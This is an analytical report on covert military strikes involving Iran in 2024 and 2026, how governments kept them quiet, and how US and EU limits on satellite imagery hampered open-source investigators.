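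Iranian officials denied all of this. ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan* quotes Foreign Minister Hossein Amirabdollahian, who said the event "was not a strike" and compared the drones to children's toys. On 22 April, foreign ministry spokesman Nasser Kanaani said the attack had caused "no damage whatsoever" and was therefore "not worthy of addressing".

IRNA's *Images disprove claims Iran's air defenses were damaged in suspected Israeli attacks* (2024) then used the commercial images to dispute the analysts' conclusions, citing CNN's early finding and arguing that the dark patch in Planet's picture was only the radar's shadow. That doubt might have been reasonable with a single blurry image, but Albright's institute published two sharper ones the same day, taken by Airbus satellites on 19 and 20 April. According to The Jerusalem Post (2024), they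 appeared to show that the radar vehicle had probably caught fire, with marks nearby from the fluid used to put it out. Somebody had then covered the vehicle, and by the next day another one stood in its place. Chris Biggers, a former US government imagery analyst, told the Economist that the replacement was a different type of radar that could not do the same job, and called the swap "a case of denial and deception".

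Attribution again came mostly from people. Ynet's *Satellite images reveal damage after attack on Iran's Isfahan air base* cites a senior American official who told ABC News that fighter jets had apparently launched three missiles at the radar site. But an air strike leaves more clues outside the target than a bomb in a table does. Iraqis found missile debris south of Baghdad, which suggested that Israeli jets had fired from Iraqi airspace. Nadimi also argued that small quadcopter drones could not have done so much damage.

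Iran did not openly retaliate for the strike. Its next direct attack on Israel came at the start of October. BBC's *What satellite images reveal about Israel's strikes on Iran* counts it as the second of the year, after the one on 13 April. Tehran presented the October attack as revenge for the killing of Hamas and Hezbollah leaders, not for the strike that cost it a radar.

### Why both governments played it down

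Kanaani's remark is the closest Iran came to giving an official reason for letting the matter drop, and it depends on the claim that nothing was damaged. Israel gave no reason because it did not officially admit to the strike. The motives of both governments therefore have to be inferred.

The small scale of the damage may explain why Iran did not retaliate, since one burnt vehicle is easier to ignore than a wrecked factory. But Iran covered the radar and parked a different one in its place, which suggests that it did not consider the loss trivial. The loss was not trivial in military terms either. The Associated Press judged that it "would represent far more damage" than Iran's whole barrage had done in Israel.

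Iran's wish to hide its weak defenses explains the cover-up better. Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, said the strike showed that Israel could get through Iran's air defenses. Israel presumably knew what it had hit, so the deception was more useful for misleading others, including Iranians who had just watched their government celebrate an attack on Israel. This motive can't explain Israel's behavior, though, because an attacker would normally want to advertise a weakness it had just exposed in a rival.

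The two governments might also have reached an understanding beforehand. An attacker can use a very limited strike to signal to its rival that it wants to stop there. A private warning is also possible, but the main news reports from that week do not describe one, so it remains a guess.

Israel's silence was partly habit, since it rarely claims its operations in Iran. But it chose to acknowledge bombing Iran again in October 2024, in a much larger attack that nobody could have dismissed as toys. Its military said it had hit "missile manufacturing facilities" (Taipei Times, 2024), and Iran confirmed that Israel had targeted Khuzestan province.

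The remaining explanation is fear of a wider war, which analysts quoted by the Associated Press at the time saw as the motive on both sides. It is the best single explanation of Israel's silence. By staying silent, Israel gave up a propaganda victory and left Iran free to deny the damage. Fear of escalation and embarrassment both gave Iran reason to deny it, and the public evidence can't separate the two motives.

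Comparing the two cases stage by stage also helps to explain why Iran admitted more in 2020:

| Stage | Natanz, 2020 | Isfahan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 2 July: anonymous email, then Iran's announcement | 19 April: air-defense fire and grounded flights |
| Located | 2 July: Hinz and Albright named the building | By 21 April: analysts identified the S-300 battery |
| Shown to have done damage | 2 July: Iran's own photographs; 3 July: Planet's image | 21 April: BBC Verify and Iran International; Iran disputed it |
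| Attributed | 5 July: an unnamed official blamed Israel | 19 April: an unnamed American official described an air strike |
| Acknowledged | Iran admitted serious damage on 5 July and sabotage on 23 August; Cohen all but claimed it in 2021 | Iran admitted only a harmless drone attack; Israel made no official claim |

Leaders face the most pressure to retaliate when the public knows both that an attack did serious harm and who carried it out. In 2020 Iran could admit the harm because the culprit was still officially unknown. In 2024 almost everyone assumed the culprit was Israel, which Iran had attacked six days earlier. Iran therefore denied the harm, as Syria had in 2007.

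Another difference was that Iran could replace a truck overnight, or at least appear to, but not a factory that had taken years to build. The photographs from Isfahan persuaded most outside analysts within a few days. But Iran only needed a story that would let it do nothing, even if analysts did not believe it, and Kanaani had used that story to dismiss the matter before the clearest images came out.

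## Secret Saudi and Emirati strikes on Iran in 2026

Nearly two years after the strike near Isfahan, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, starting with air strikes on 28 February 2026. Before Washington and Tehran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, Iran fired missiles and drones at all six Gulf Arab monarchies, hitting airports, oil plants and Amazon data centers. Two of the six, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), described themselves as bystanders who took only defensive action. In May, officials told reporters that both had also secretly attacked targets inside Iran.

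Iran formally accused the UAE at the United Nations but kept quiet in public about the Saudi strikes. Tehran and Riyadh then reportedly reached a private understanding to stop the attacks. The Saudi case fits collusive secrecy better than Natanz or Isfahan does, although almost all the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

### What officials told reporters

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 11 May that the UAE had secretly attacked Iran. Its main example, according to Ynet's *UAE secretly struck Iran*, was an air strike in early April that started a large fire at the refinery on Lavan Island, in the Persian Gulf, and disabled much of the plant. According to The New Arab's *UAE attacked Iran last month*, the Journal gave no exact date, and the news agency AFP could not verify the account. The Emirati foreign ministry declined to discuss the strikes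 and pointed to earlier statements that the country had a right to respond to hostile acts, including by force.

Reuters reported the Saudi strikes a day later in *Saudi Arabia launched covert attacks on Iran as regional war widened*. Two Western and two Iranian officials said the Saudi air force had carried out numerous strikes on Iran, which the Western officials dated to late March. One called them "tit-for-tat strikes" for attacks on the kingdom. Reuters could not confirm what the Saudis had hit. A senior Saudi foreign ministry official did not say whether the strikes had happened, and Iran's foreign ministry did not reply.

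The New York Times followed within two days with Schmitt and Nereim's *Saudi Arabia and UAE carried out secret attacks in Iran*. Two current senior American officials and one former one confirmed to the newspaper that both states had struck Iran, but would not describe the targets or give dates.

On 29 May the Journal reported a much larger Emirati campaign than earlier reports had described. According to Ynet's summary, the UAE had struck dozens of targets in coordination with the United States and Israel, from near the start of the war until the day after the ceasefire announcement. Some of the strikes retaliated for Iranian attacks on Emirati oil and gas plants. The UAE and Israel together hit the petrochemical complex at Asaluyeh, and international criticism then led Washington to tell Israel to stop attacking energy facilities.

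| Reported attack | Date | Source of the claim | What the attacker has not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi air strikes on Iranian soil | Late March | Two Western and two Iranian officials (Reuters); three American officials, without dates (New York Times) | That the strikes took place; no target is known |
| Emirati drone attacks on Qeshm and other island targets | 1 April | Iran's ambassador to the United Nations | Any Emirati role |
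| Emirati air strike on the Lavan refinery | 8 April, by Iran's account | People familiar with the matter (Wall Street Journal); an Iranian news agency | Any Emirati role; Iran confirmed the fire |
| Emirati and Israeli strike on Asaluyeh | Uncertain | People familiar with the matter (Wall Street Journal); Bloomberg's sources | Any Emirati role |
| Dozens of Emirati strikes, including on Abu Musa island and Bandar Abbas | From near the start of the war to the day after the ceasefire announcement | People familiar with the matter (Wall Street Journal) | The whole campaign |

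The date of the Asaluyeh strike is uncertain. i24NEWS's *Saudi Arabia, UAE launched direct strikes on Iran*, relaying Bloomberg, puts it on 6 May, but this is probably a mistake because the Journal says the Emirati campaign ended a month earlier.

The Saudi strikes have better sources than the Emirati ones, but far fewer details. Two Iranian officials, as well as Western officials, confirmed them, and the Iranians had no obvious reason to invent a humiliation that their own government had not mentioned. For the Emirati strikes, the Journal's sources and Iran's official complaint both named Qeshm. Iran did so six weeks before the Journal, which is some corroboration, but the Journal's sources could have read the complaint.

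### A wrecked drone and a fighter jet

Outsiders had suspected a Gulf role for months. As early as 3 March, two sources told Axios that the UAE was considering military action (*UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads*, 2026). In mid-March, footage appeared of a fighter jet over Iran that belonged to neither the United States nor Israel, according to JNS's *UAE, Saudi Arabia conducted secret strikes against Iran*.

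The best physical evidence was a wrecked drone. On 2 April Iran shot one down over the southern city of Shiraz, and the Iranian news agency Tasnim published photographs of what it called an American MQ-9 Reaper. Independent analysts soon identified it as a Wing Loong II, a Chinese-made drone of similar size. EurAsian Times' *Iran Downs Chinese Wing Loong II Over Shiraz* (2026) reports that they compared the proportions of the fuselage and the shape of the joint between wing and body, and spotted a blade-shaped antenna on the wing that the Reaper does not have. They also pointed out that the wreck had no visible housing for a rear propeller, but this is a poor clue because the Wing Loong II has a rear propeller too.

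The drone's model was not enough to establish who owned it. Neither the United States nor Israel is known to fly the Wing Loong II, and Nicole Grajewski says in Middle East Eye's *Chinese drone downed in Iran* that Iran has none. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both fly it, but so do Pakistan, Egypt and several other countries. Pakistan was trying to broker a ceasefire at the time and had little reason to send one over Shiraz. The drone's mission was also unclear from the wreck. The Wing Loong II can carry missiles, but it is also a reconnaissance aircraft, and this one may have been scouting for American forces.

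The jet said to have bombed Lavan was a Mirage 2000-9, which only the UAE flies, so a genuine picture of one attacking the refinery would have identified the attacker. Pictures of a Mirage circulated on 8 April, but EurAsian Times' *UAE Mirage 2000-9 Jets Suspected in Lavan Refinery Strike After U.S.-Iran Ceasefire* (2026) notes that nobody could establish whether they were authentic. Reports citing the Emirati defense ministry said the Mirage was flying that morning to intercept Iranian missiles and drones. Five weeks later, journalists were still cautious about such pictures. Air Data News cites a Guardian report that images "appeared to show" Mirages and Wing Loongs inside Iran.

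Satellite images helped establish only the damage. NE Herald's *Ceasefire under strain* (2026) reports that NASA images showed a fire on Lavan, but commercial images that might have shown more were scarce during the war. An American defense official narrowed the list of suspects more than any image did, telling Axios on the day of the attack that neither the United States nor Israel had bombed the refinery. That left very few air forces with both the means and a motive.

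### Iran's accusations

On 3 April Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baqaei, posted photographs of the drone. Liu's *Iran demands explanations from Saudis and UAE* quotes him demanding clarification from "either of the TWO STATES of the region" that used it, though he did not name the states.

Five days later the accusation became more specific. The state refining company said an enemy had attacked Lavan at 10 a.m. on 8 April, and Iran International's *Iran hints at UAE role in post-truce attack on Lavan Island* (2026) reports that Mizan, a news agency affiliated with Iran's judiciary, blamed Emirati Mirages the same day. Iran also retaliated openly. State television, quoted in AFP's *Iran attacked Kuwait, UAE after strikes on its oil facilities* (2026), announced missile and drone attacks on the UAE and Kuwait a few hours after the refinery was hit. Nobody had accused Kuwait of bombing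 Lavan, so the choice of targets is weak evidence of whom Iran's commanders held responsible.

Iran made the formal accusation in a letter from its ambassador to the UN Security Council, released on 16 April, 25 days before the Journal's story. According to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, the letter said the UAE had carried out three attacks on Iranian islands on 1 April with Turkish Akinci drones. It listed the first at 10:12 a.m. and the second, by two drones, at 10:56, both on Qeshm. The letter attracted far less attention than the leaks did, probably because a government at war has an obvious reason to accuse its neighbors.

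A month later, on 14 May, after the American newspaper reports had come out, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the UAE had been "directly involved" in the aggression against Iran and "may even have acted directly against us". The hedge is odd, because Iran had already told the Security Council the minute at which Emirati bombs fell. He may have been giving the UAE a chance to back down, or just speaking imprecisely.

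Saudi Arabia was one of the two possible owners of the drone, but Iran never accuses it of bombing the country in the statements quoted in these reports. The Iranian officials who confirmed the Saudi strikes did so anonymously.

### The understanding between Riyadh and Tehran

Saudi Arabia had publicly warned Iran before it acted. On 19 March, hours after eight ballistic missiles exploded over Riyadh, the foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, said the kingdom reserved the right to take military action. Three days later it expelled Iran's military attaché and four other members of the embassy staff. But it kept in regular contact with Tehran, partly through the Iranian ambassador, who stayed in Riyadh.

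According to Reuters, Iranian and Western officials said Saudi Arabia made Iran aware of the strikes, and that intensive talks and Saudi threats of further retaliation followed. These led to an informal understanding to de-escalate, which took effect in the week before the wider ceasefire. One of the Iranian officials confirmed the understanding and said its aim was to "cease hostilities, safeguard mutual interests, and prevent the escalation of tensions".

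It is unclear when Saudi Arabia told Iran about the strikes. JNS took the Reuters report to mean that Saudi Arabia warned Iran in advance, while The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Secretly Struck Iran After Iranian Attacks, Reuters Reports* says it informed Iran afterwards. Reuters' wording is consistent with both. An advance warning would have let Iran move people out of danger, which would make the strikes closer to a demonstration. A message afterwards would have been a private claim of responsibility. In either case, Saudi Arabia let Iran know which strikes were Saudi. Any secret attacker in that war had to do this for a threat to strike again to mean much, because American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran every day.

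Reuters checked the account against Saudi defense ministry statements and counted more than 105 drone and missile attacks on the kingdom from 25 to 31 March, about 15 a day, and just over 25 from 1 to 6 April, about 4 a day. Western sources judged that the projectiles in the last days before the ceasefire came from Iraq, where Iran has allied militias, rather than from Iran itself. This fits an Iranian promise to hold fire, but Iran may have been firing less at all its targets. Testing that would require figures for the other targets over the same two weeks.

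The calm was also brief. On 7 and 8 April the ministry reported 31 drones and 16 missiles, a higher daily rate than in late March. Saudi Arabia considered retaliating against both Iran and Iraq. Pakistan sent fighter jets to reassure the Saudis and urged restraint. The Saudi-Iranian contacts still continued.

The Journal's report of 29 May supports the claim that Riyadh wanted to limit the fighting. It says that in early April, days before the ceasefire, Saudi Arabia complained to Washington that Emirati strikes were raising the risk of attacks on the region's energy facilities, and asked it to press the UAE to stop. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had earlier refused to join a coordinated military campaign, which frustrated the Emirati president.

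### Whether this was collusive secrecy

Both governments knew about the Saudi strikes and neither told the public, which is enough to count as collusive secrecy. None of the reports describes an agreement to keep quiet. The understanding between the two governments covered attacks, and their collusion over secrecy seems to have been tacit, as it was in the Korean War.

In France 24's *Why did Saudi Arabia and the UAE allegedly carry out secret bombing* (2026), Andreas Krieg of King's College London explains the secrecy almost exactly as Carson does. He argues that Saudi Arabia did not want to humiliate Iran publicly, because that would probably have forced Iran to retaliate. He describes the strikes as a message for the Iranian authorities and "not for the whole country". However, Krieg is inferring this motive from the outside, and Saudi Arabia had other reasons to say nothing.

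The most obvious motive is neutrality. Saudi Arabia had opposed the war, and admitting to air strikes would have made it a combatant on the same side as Israel, which is deeply unpopular in the region. It would also have contradicted public statements by prominent Saudis. Days before the Reuters story, Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief, wrote in a Saudi newspaper that the leadership "chose to endure the pains caused by a neighbor". These motives are enough to explain the Saudi silence, but they are hard to separate from fear of escalation, because countries that stay out of a war tend to be attacked less. Analysts told the New York Times that Gulf officials feared an admission would bring more Iranian attacks.

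Saudi neutrality does not explain why Iran kept quiet, since publicizing a Saudi air raid would have helped Tehran justify its own attacks on the kingdom. Shahin Modarres, another analyst interviewed by France 24, says that Iran presents itself as the victim of American and Israeli aggression and that open involvement by Gulf states would undermine that story. But Iran told the Security Council that the UAE was involved, so neither this concern nor embarrassment at being bombed by a neighbor can have weighed very heavily.

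The clearest difference between the two neighbors is that Saudi Arabia was negotiating a halt with Tehran, while the UAE rarely engaged in public diplomacy with it. That supports the escalation argument, but the UAE also reportedly attacked far more often, flew a type of jet that no other country has, and worked closely with Israel, which made it a more useful country for Iran to blame. Saudi bombs may also have fallen where nobody outside the Iranian government noticed, in which case Iran never had to explain them. On balance, fear of a wider war is the best explanation of Iran's silence, and one of several good explanations of Saudi Arabia's.

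The Emirati strikes were not collusive secrecy, because Iran complained about them. They are closer to the contested denial in eastern Ukraine, except that the UAE mostly refused to comment where Moscow issued flat denials. Krieg thinks it wanted to avoid feeding Iran's portrayal of it as Israel's Arab partner. The date of the Lavan strike gave it another reason. President Trump had announced the ceasefire the night before, and an admission would have made the UAE look as if it had broken a truce made by its main protector. (One of the Journal's sources said that Washington didn't mind, because the ceasefire had not formally taken effect.)

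### Exposure by officials

The Saudi strikes went through the five stages in an unusual order. The public learned who had attacked before it learned where, and the May reports named no site that an analyst could look up. Better satellite coverage would have made little difference, because after a month of American and Israeli bombing, an analyst who found a fresh crater in Iran had no reason to suspect Saudi Arabia.

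Some officials know who ordered a strike, which images usually can't show. But readers have to take the word of officials, who choose what to reveal and when. All four reports appeared more than a month after the ceasefire, when disclosure was less likely to restart the fighting. Washington waited until 2008 to speak about the Syrian reactor for similar reasons. The motives of the officials behind the four reports are unknown. The Americans may have wanted to show that Gulf partners had done their share, since one of the Journal's sources said the White House quietly welcomed Emirati participation. The Iranians may have wanted credit for the arrangement with Riyadh.

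The attackers' allies were the worst at keeping the secret. In March Trump told reporters that the Saudi crown prince was "fighting with us". Later that month, at a conference in Miami hosted by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, he said that Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE, Bahrain and Kuwait had all fought. At least part of this seems to have been true, but his remarks did not settle the question, because he gave no details and included three countries that no later report credits with an attack. In May the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that he had visited the UAE during the war, which the UAE denied.

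Carson's theory focuses on whether a rival will keep the secret. Iran apparently kept Saudi Arabia's, at least officially. American officials had less reason to keep it, because Saudi participation made the United States look less alone in its war and any Iranian reprisal would fall mainly on the Saudis.

### After the leaks

Saudi Arabia kept trying to limit its conflict with Iran after its secret strikes were exposed. In late July, however, it openly attacked Iran's allies in Iraq. China Daily's *Saudis confirm joint strikes with US* (2026) reports that Riyadh confirmed striking "Iran-aligned terrorist militias" there and called this self-defense after attacks on Saudi oil facilities. Amiri, Lee and colleagues, in *US-Iran conflict enters new phase as Saudi Arabia helps hit proxies*, saw this public role as a new phase of the war. Yet according to Israel National News' *Despite Iran strikes*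 (2026), which relays Axios, the Saudi defense minister told Vice President JD Vance that the kingdom still sought de-escalation with Iran itself.

The July announcement makes neutrality a weaker explanation for the silence in March, because Saudi Arabia was willing to be seen fighting as long as its declared enemy was a militia in Iraq and not the government in Tehran. By then, however, after four months of war, the May leaks had already damaged its claim to be a bystander, so it had less neutrality to protect.

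The UAE's relations with Iran stayed hostile. At the end of August, the UAE intercepted an Iranian drone over its waters and threatened to respond "decisively to aggressors" (Rising, 2026, *UAE intercepts Iranian drone over its waters in ‘dangerous escalation’*). Saudi Arabia continued to urge restraint. *Trump tells advisers he may hold off on Iran attacks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in mid-November Trump was inclined not to attack Iran again unless it provoked him, after Saudi Arabia and Turkey had advised him against new strikes.

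## How the supply of images was cut during the 2026 Iran war

During the first week of the war with Iran, reporters could check official statements against commercial satellite images within a day or two. On 2 March 2026, CNN published images of a smoking operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet released details of the attack. The next day, the New York Times published a first survey of damage to American military sites around the Gulf. Much of this imagery came from Planet, which began holding back new images on 6 March. By the time Saudi Arabia and the UAE were secretly bombing Iran, outsiders had lost their best source of current images of the region.

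### From four days to indefinite

Planet normally releases a picture within hours of taking it. As CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) recounts in the Columbia Journalism Review, the company changed that rule for the Middle East three times in a month:

| Announced | Delay for new images | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96 hours | Gulf states, Iraq, Kuwait and "adjacent conflict zones" |
| 10 March | 14 days | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
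| 4 April | Indefinite, backdated to 9 March | The same |

Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government, but in March a spokesperson said the change was not the result of "a directive or requirement from any government", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, however, the company told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the area voluntarily and indefinitely. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

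Because the new rule was backdated, it also covered nearly two weeks of images, taken up to about 21 March, that the 14-day rule would have released by 4 April.

Planet said it would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. That helps an investigator who already knows which building to ask about, but it does much less for one who searches daily images for unreported events, which is how Bellingcat's team had found some of its stories. In terms of the five stages of exposure, case-by-case release can still help to show damage, but it makes an unreported event much harder to notice.

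Vantor, the other large American supplier, has long refused to distribute images of American and allied bases, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). In wartime it may also limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of places where allied forces are operating or which an adversary is attacking. Vantor said it made these decisions independently and told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's email. Either Planet overstated how many companies the government had asked, or the government saw no need to ask a company whose rules already restricted these images.

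Vantor exempted the journalists in its news program from delays on images of Iran, but it has never given them pictures of American, NATO or allied forces. The pictures it released to the media early in the war mostly showed damage to Iranian sites. So the public could see much more of what the United States had bombed than of what Iran had hit.

### Whether the limits still hold

The restrictions were still in force in early December 2026, though their extent had changed several times. On 5 July the headline of a trade report, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), said that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. If so, the restoration was partial or brief. Four days later Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, reported that a New York Times investigation had found American operators still limiting sharp images of Iran and its neighbors.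 The investigation also found gaps far from the fighting, including at Edwards Air Force Base in California and in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. In late August Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) described the restrictions as continuing.

The limits then seem to have eased. Apollo Mapping, an image reseller, wrote on 6 October in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. A reseller has a commercial interest in saying this, but it also finds out quickly when an order fails. Planet had also let Reuters distribute a picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

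By 12 November, the limits covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed, according to a New York Times report summarized in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described Planet's limits as affecting Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that companies were still restricting imagery of the region. Several of these accounts rely on the New York Times, so they are not fully independent, but they agree that the limits outlasted the April ceasefire by almost eight months.

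### Protecting soldiers or avoiding embarrassment

Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its pictures "to target allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians". Рудич writes that data from foreign satellites had reportedly contributed to deadly strikes on American bases in the Gulf. But an American company has no control over foreign satellites, and CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American supplier. Several news organizations reported that Iran was getting imagery from China and targeting data from Russia.

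Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepts the case for a delay but not for an indefinite one. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. That is true for ships, aircraft and mobile launchers, which will have moved by then, but less clearly true for a radar station or a fuel depot, because a two-week-old image can still show an attacker that it missed and should try again. However, Iran soon published its own satellite images documenting more than a hundred strikes, so it could evidently check its results without Planet's images.

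Lair suspects that the real motive was embarrassment, and Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space security, reached a similar view in *'It probably will start a precedent'*. She thought the policy affected the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. The early images were embarrassing because they showed more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged and helped to implicate the United States in the bombing of a girls' school. But the first delay also came within a week of the deaths in Kuwait, which would have alarmed any company whose images might show where soldiers were sleeping. The timing fits both embarrassment and concern for soldiers' safety, and the government agencies that CJR approached declined to comment or did not respond.

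The school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab, is the best example of what outsiders could do before the cut. A missile hit it on 28 February and killed about 175 people, most of them children. *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes how several newsrooms investigated the strike. Satellite images showed that a precision weapon had hit the building, and investigators used video to identify the missile as a Tomahawk, which pointed to the United States. President Trump denied American involvement. News organizations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

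If the attack had come ten days later, investigators would probably have had the video but not Planet's pictures of the damage. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that a delay mainly reduces the certainty investigators can reach quickly. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, told CJR that the blackout removes independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when governments are still arguing about what happened. Those hours also matter in Carson's theory, because a leader is under the most pressure to retaliate while the attack is news.

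### The law, and the request that avoided it

American companies have needed a federal license to photograph the Earth from space since 1992. A provision of the license, known as "shutter control", lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security. Because the order goes to a satellite operator and not to a newspaper, it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press. A 2020 update narrowed the power, partly because foreign satellites could collect much of the same data, and required any restriction to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the government has never formally used shutter control.

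A separate rule, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of the 1990s, limits how sharp an American company's pictures of Israel may be, but it could not have justified withholding pictures of Iran or Kuwait. The limit depends on what foreign companies already sell. According to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, regulators eased it from 2 meters to 0.4 meters after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries offered better images than the old limit allowed. KeepTrack calls the amendment the only restriction of its kind in US law that names a country. Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, points out that the text mentions only Israel, leaving it unclear whether the rule covers the West Bank and Gaza.

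The government can also buy the images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's images of the country. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite that could photograph it sharply, so one contract kept the images from everyone else. This would not work in 2026, because the buyer would have to outbid other customers for images from hundreds of satellites, some of them owned by Chinese companies.

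In April 2026 the US government asked for restrictions instead of using any of these powers to impose them. A request has an advantage over an order because the 2020 rule requiring the smallest area and the shortest period applies only to limits the government imposes. An indefinite order covering a region spanning several countries would be hard to defend under that rule, but a company can voluntarily agree to the same restrictions.

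A company also has good reasons to agree to a government request. Рудич reports that some operators get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from American defense and intelligence agencies. Defense and intelligence work is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. The government can also order a company to comply, and AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) notes that licensed companies adopt their own restrictions to avoid sanctions. Planet's compliance was legally voluntary, but that is weak evidence that it was free to refuse.

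Such quiet arrangements were already common. After October 2023, Planet delayed its images of Gaza by 30 days, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit pictures of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were "business as usual" except that the public knew about them. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, so the US government may come to rely less on requests.

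### What outsiders could still use

The Chinese company MizarVision kept publishing pictures of American bases and ships during the war, which replaced some of the imagery that American companies withheld. But outsiders saw only what MizarVision selected, and a Chinese firm has little reason to publish pictures that would embarrass Beijing. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese firms for supplying imagery to Iran. Sanctions can drive away such a company's customers and suppliers, but they don't give Washington control over its satellites.

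Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* explains that restrictions had left even well-funded investigators without commercial images. Investigators turned to the free images from the EU's Copernicus program. The New York Times used them to show how widely Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used them to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island. The images also showed damage at Amazon's data centers. In April, Bellingcat released a map of likely damage across Iran and the Gulf, built with data from Sentinel-1, the program's radar satellite.

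These satellites cover wide areas reliably, but their images are usually too coarse to show a single damaged radar. According to Abdel-Ghani's summary of the New York Times report, investigators without sharper images struggle to tell what a destroyed building was used for or what kind of weapon hit it.

Those who needed more detail could buy images from companies in other countries. Airbus, the European manufacturer, charges in the low hundreds of dollars for an image, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer images from several satellite fleets. New Lines Magazine bought imagery from Airbus for an investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, after the journalist Chris Osieck and his colleagues had modeled the smoke plumes using weather satellites and videos from the city. A single image can be enough to establish what happened to a known target, but buying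 one of every site in the Gulf every day would cost far more than most newsrooms could afford.

**Images released by Iran.** The Washington Post used Iran's own pictures to count the damage to American bases. Its reporters laid each Iranian image over the most recent sharp Planet picture they could get, and checked the apparent damage against Copernicus images. The Iranian pictures appeared to be genuine. Older Planet images also showed ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran had not shown. The reporters counted 217 damaged structures and 11 damaged pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said newer Planet images would have made their work more precise and let them be fully confident that the Iranian images were real.

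This is probably the strongest evidence that withholding images failed to keep their most sensitive subject secret. But the damage was revealed only because Iran wanted it known, and a government hiding its losses, as Iran did near Isfahan in 2024, would have published nothing.

Video from the ground can capture the missile itself, which a satellite passing an hour later can't, and investigators can geolocate it without new satellite images. Iran and its Gulf neighbors tried to stop people from filming attacks or sharing the footage. Iran blocked most Western media and had imposed a near-total communications blackout after an uprising that began in December 2025. Gulf governments detained dozens of residents and foreigners to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks. Some videos still got out, but arrests discourage others from filming, especially where few people have a view of the target.

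### Fabricated images

The shortage of trustworthy pictures also makes forgery more useful. Anyone with image-generating software can add a crater to a real picture of an air base, and while the usual suppliers are withholding theirs, few people can quickly show that the base is intact.

The Post's method of checking Iran's images also works against AI forgeries. An investigator first compares the roads, runways and rooflines with those in an older picture from a trusted source, because AI image generators often shift or invent small details. She then looks for the same damage in an image from an unrelated satellite. A hangar that has burned down, for example, should also look different in the Sentinel-2 image. She also checks that the shadows all point the same way and match the sun's position at the supposed time.

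Low-resolution public satellite images can be used to expose a forged picture of a flattened warehouse, but not a forged hole in a small radar dome, because the hole would fill less than one pixel. Damage to small, valuable military equipment is therefore the easiest to fake and the hardest to check without pictures from companies like Planet and Vantor.

### When Washington asked Europe

The Copernicus images were the most important free substitute, and on 26 May the United States asked the EU to delay some of them. According to the mapping blog Malagis, a committee of EU member states supported the request on 10 June, and the Council of the EU adopted a decision on 13 July. Starting on 15 July, the decision delayed optical and radar images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours so that other states could not use them to threaten European or allied interests.

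Two weeks later the EU withdrew the decision from its official record and declared it null and void, as Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone* reports, but the images kept arriving a day late. The EU had also been delaying other images without telling anyone. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, analyzed when images became available and found that a 24-hour delay had begun on 28 March over the eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank. The edge of the area ran through Hebron, so images of the city's western half appeared a day late. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes how outside researchers had already noticed gaps over the Red Sea in the spring of 2025, during an American bombing campaign in Yemen.

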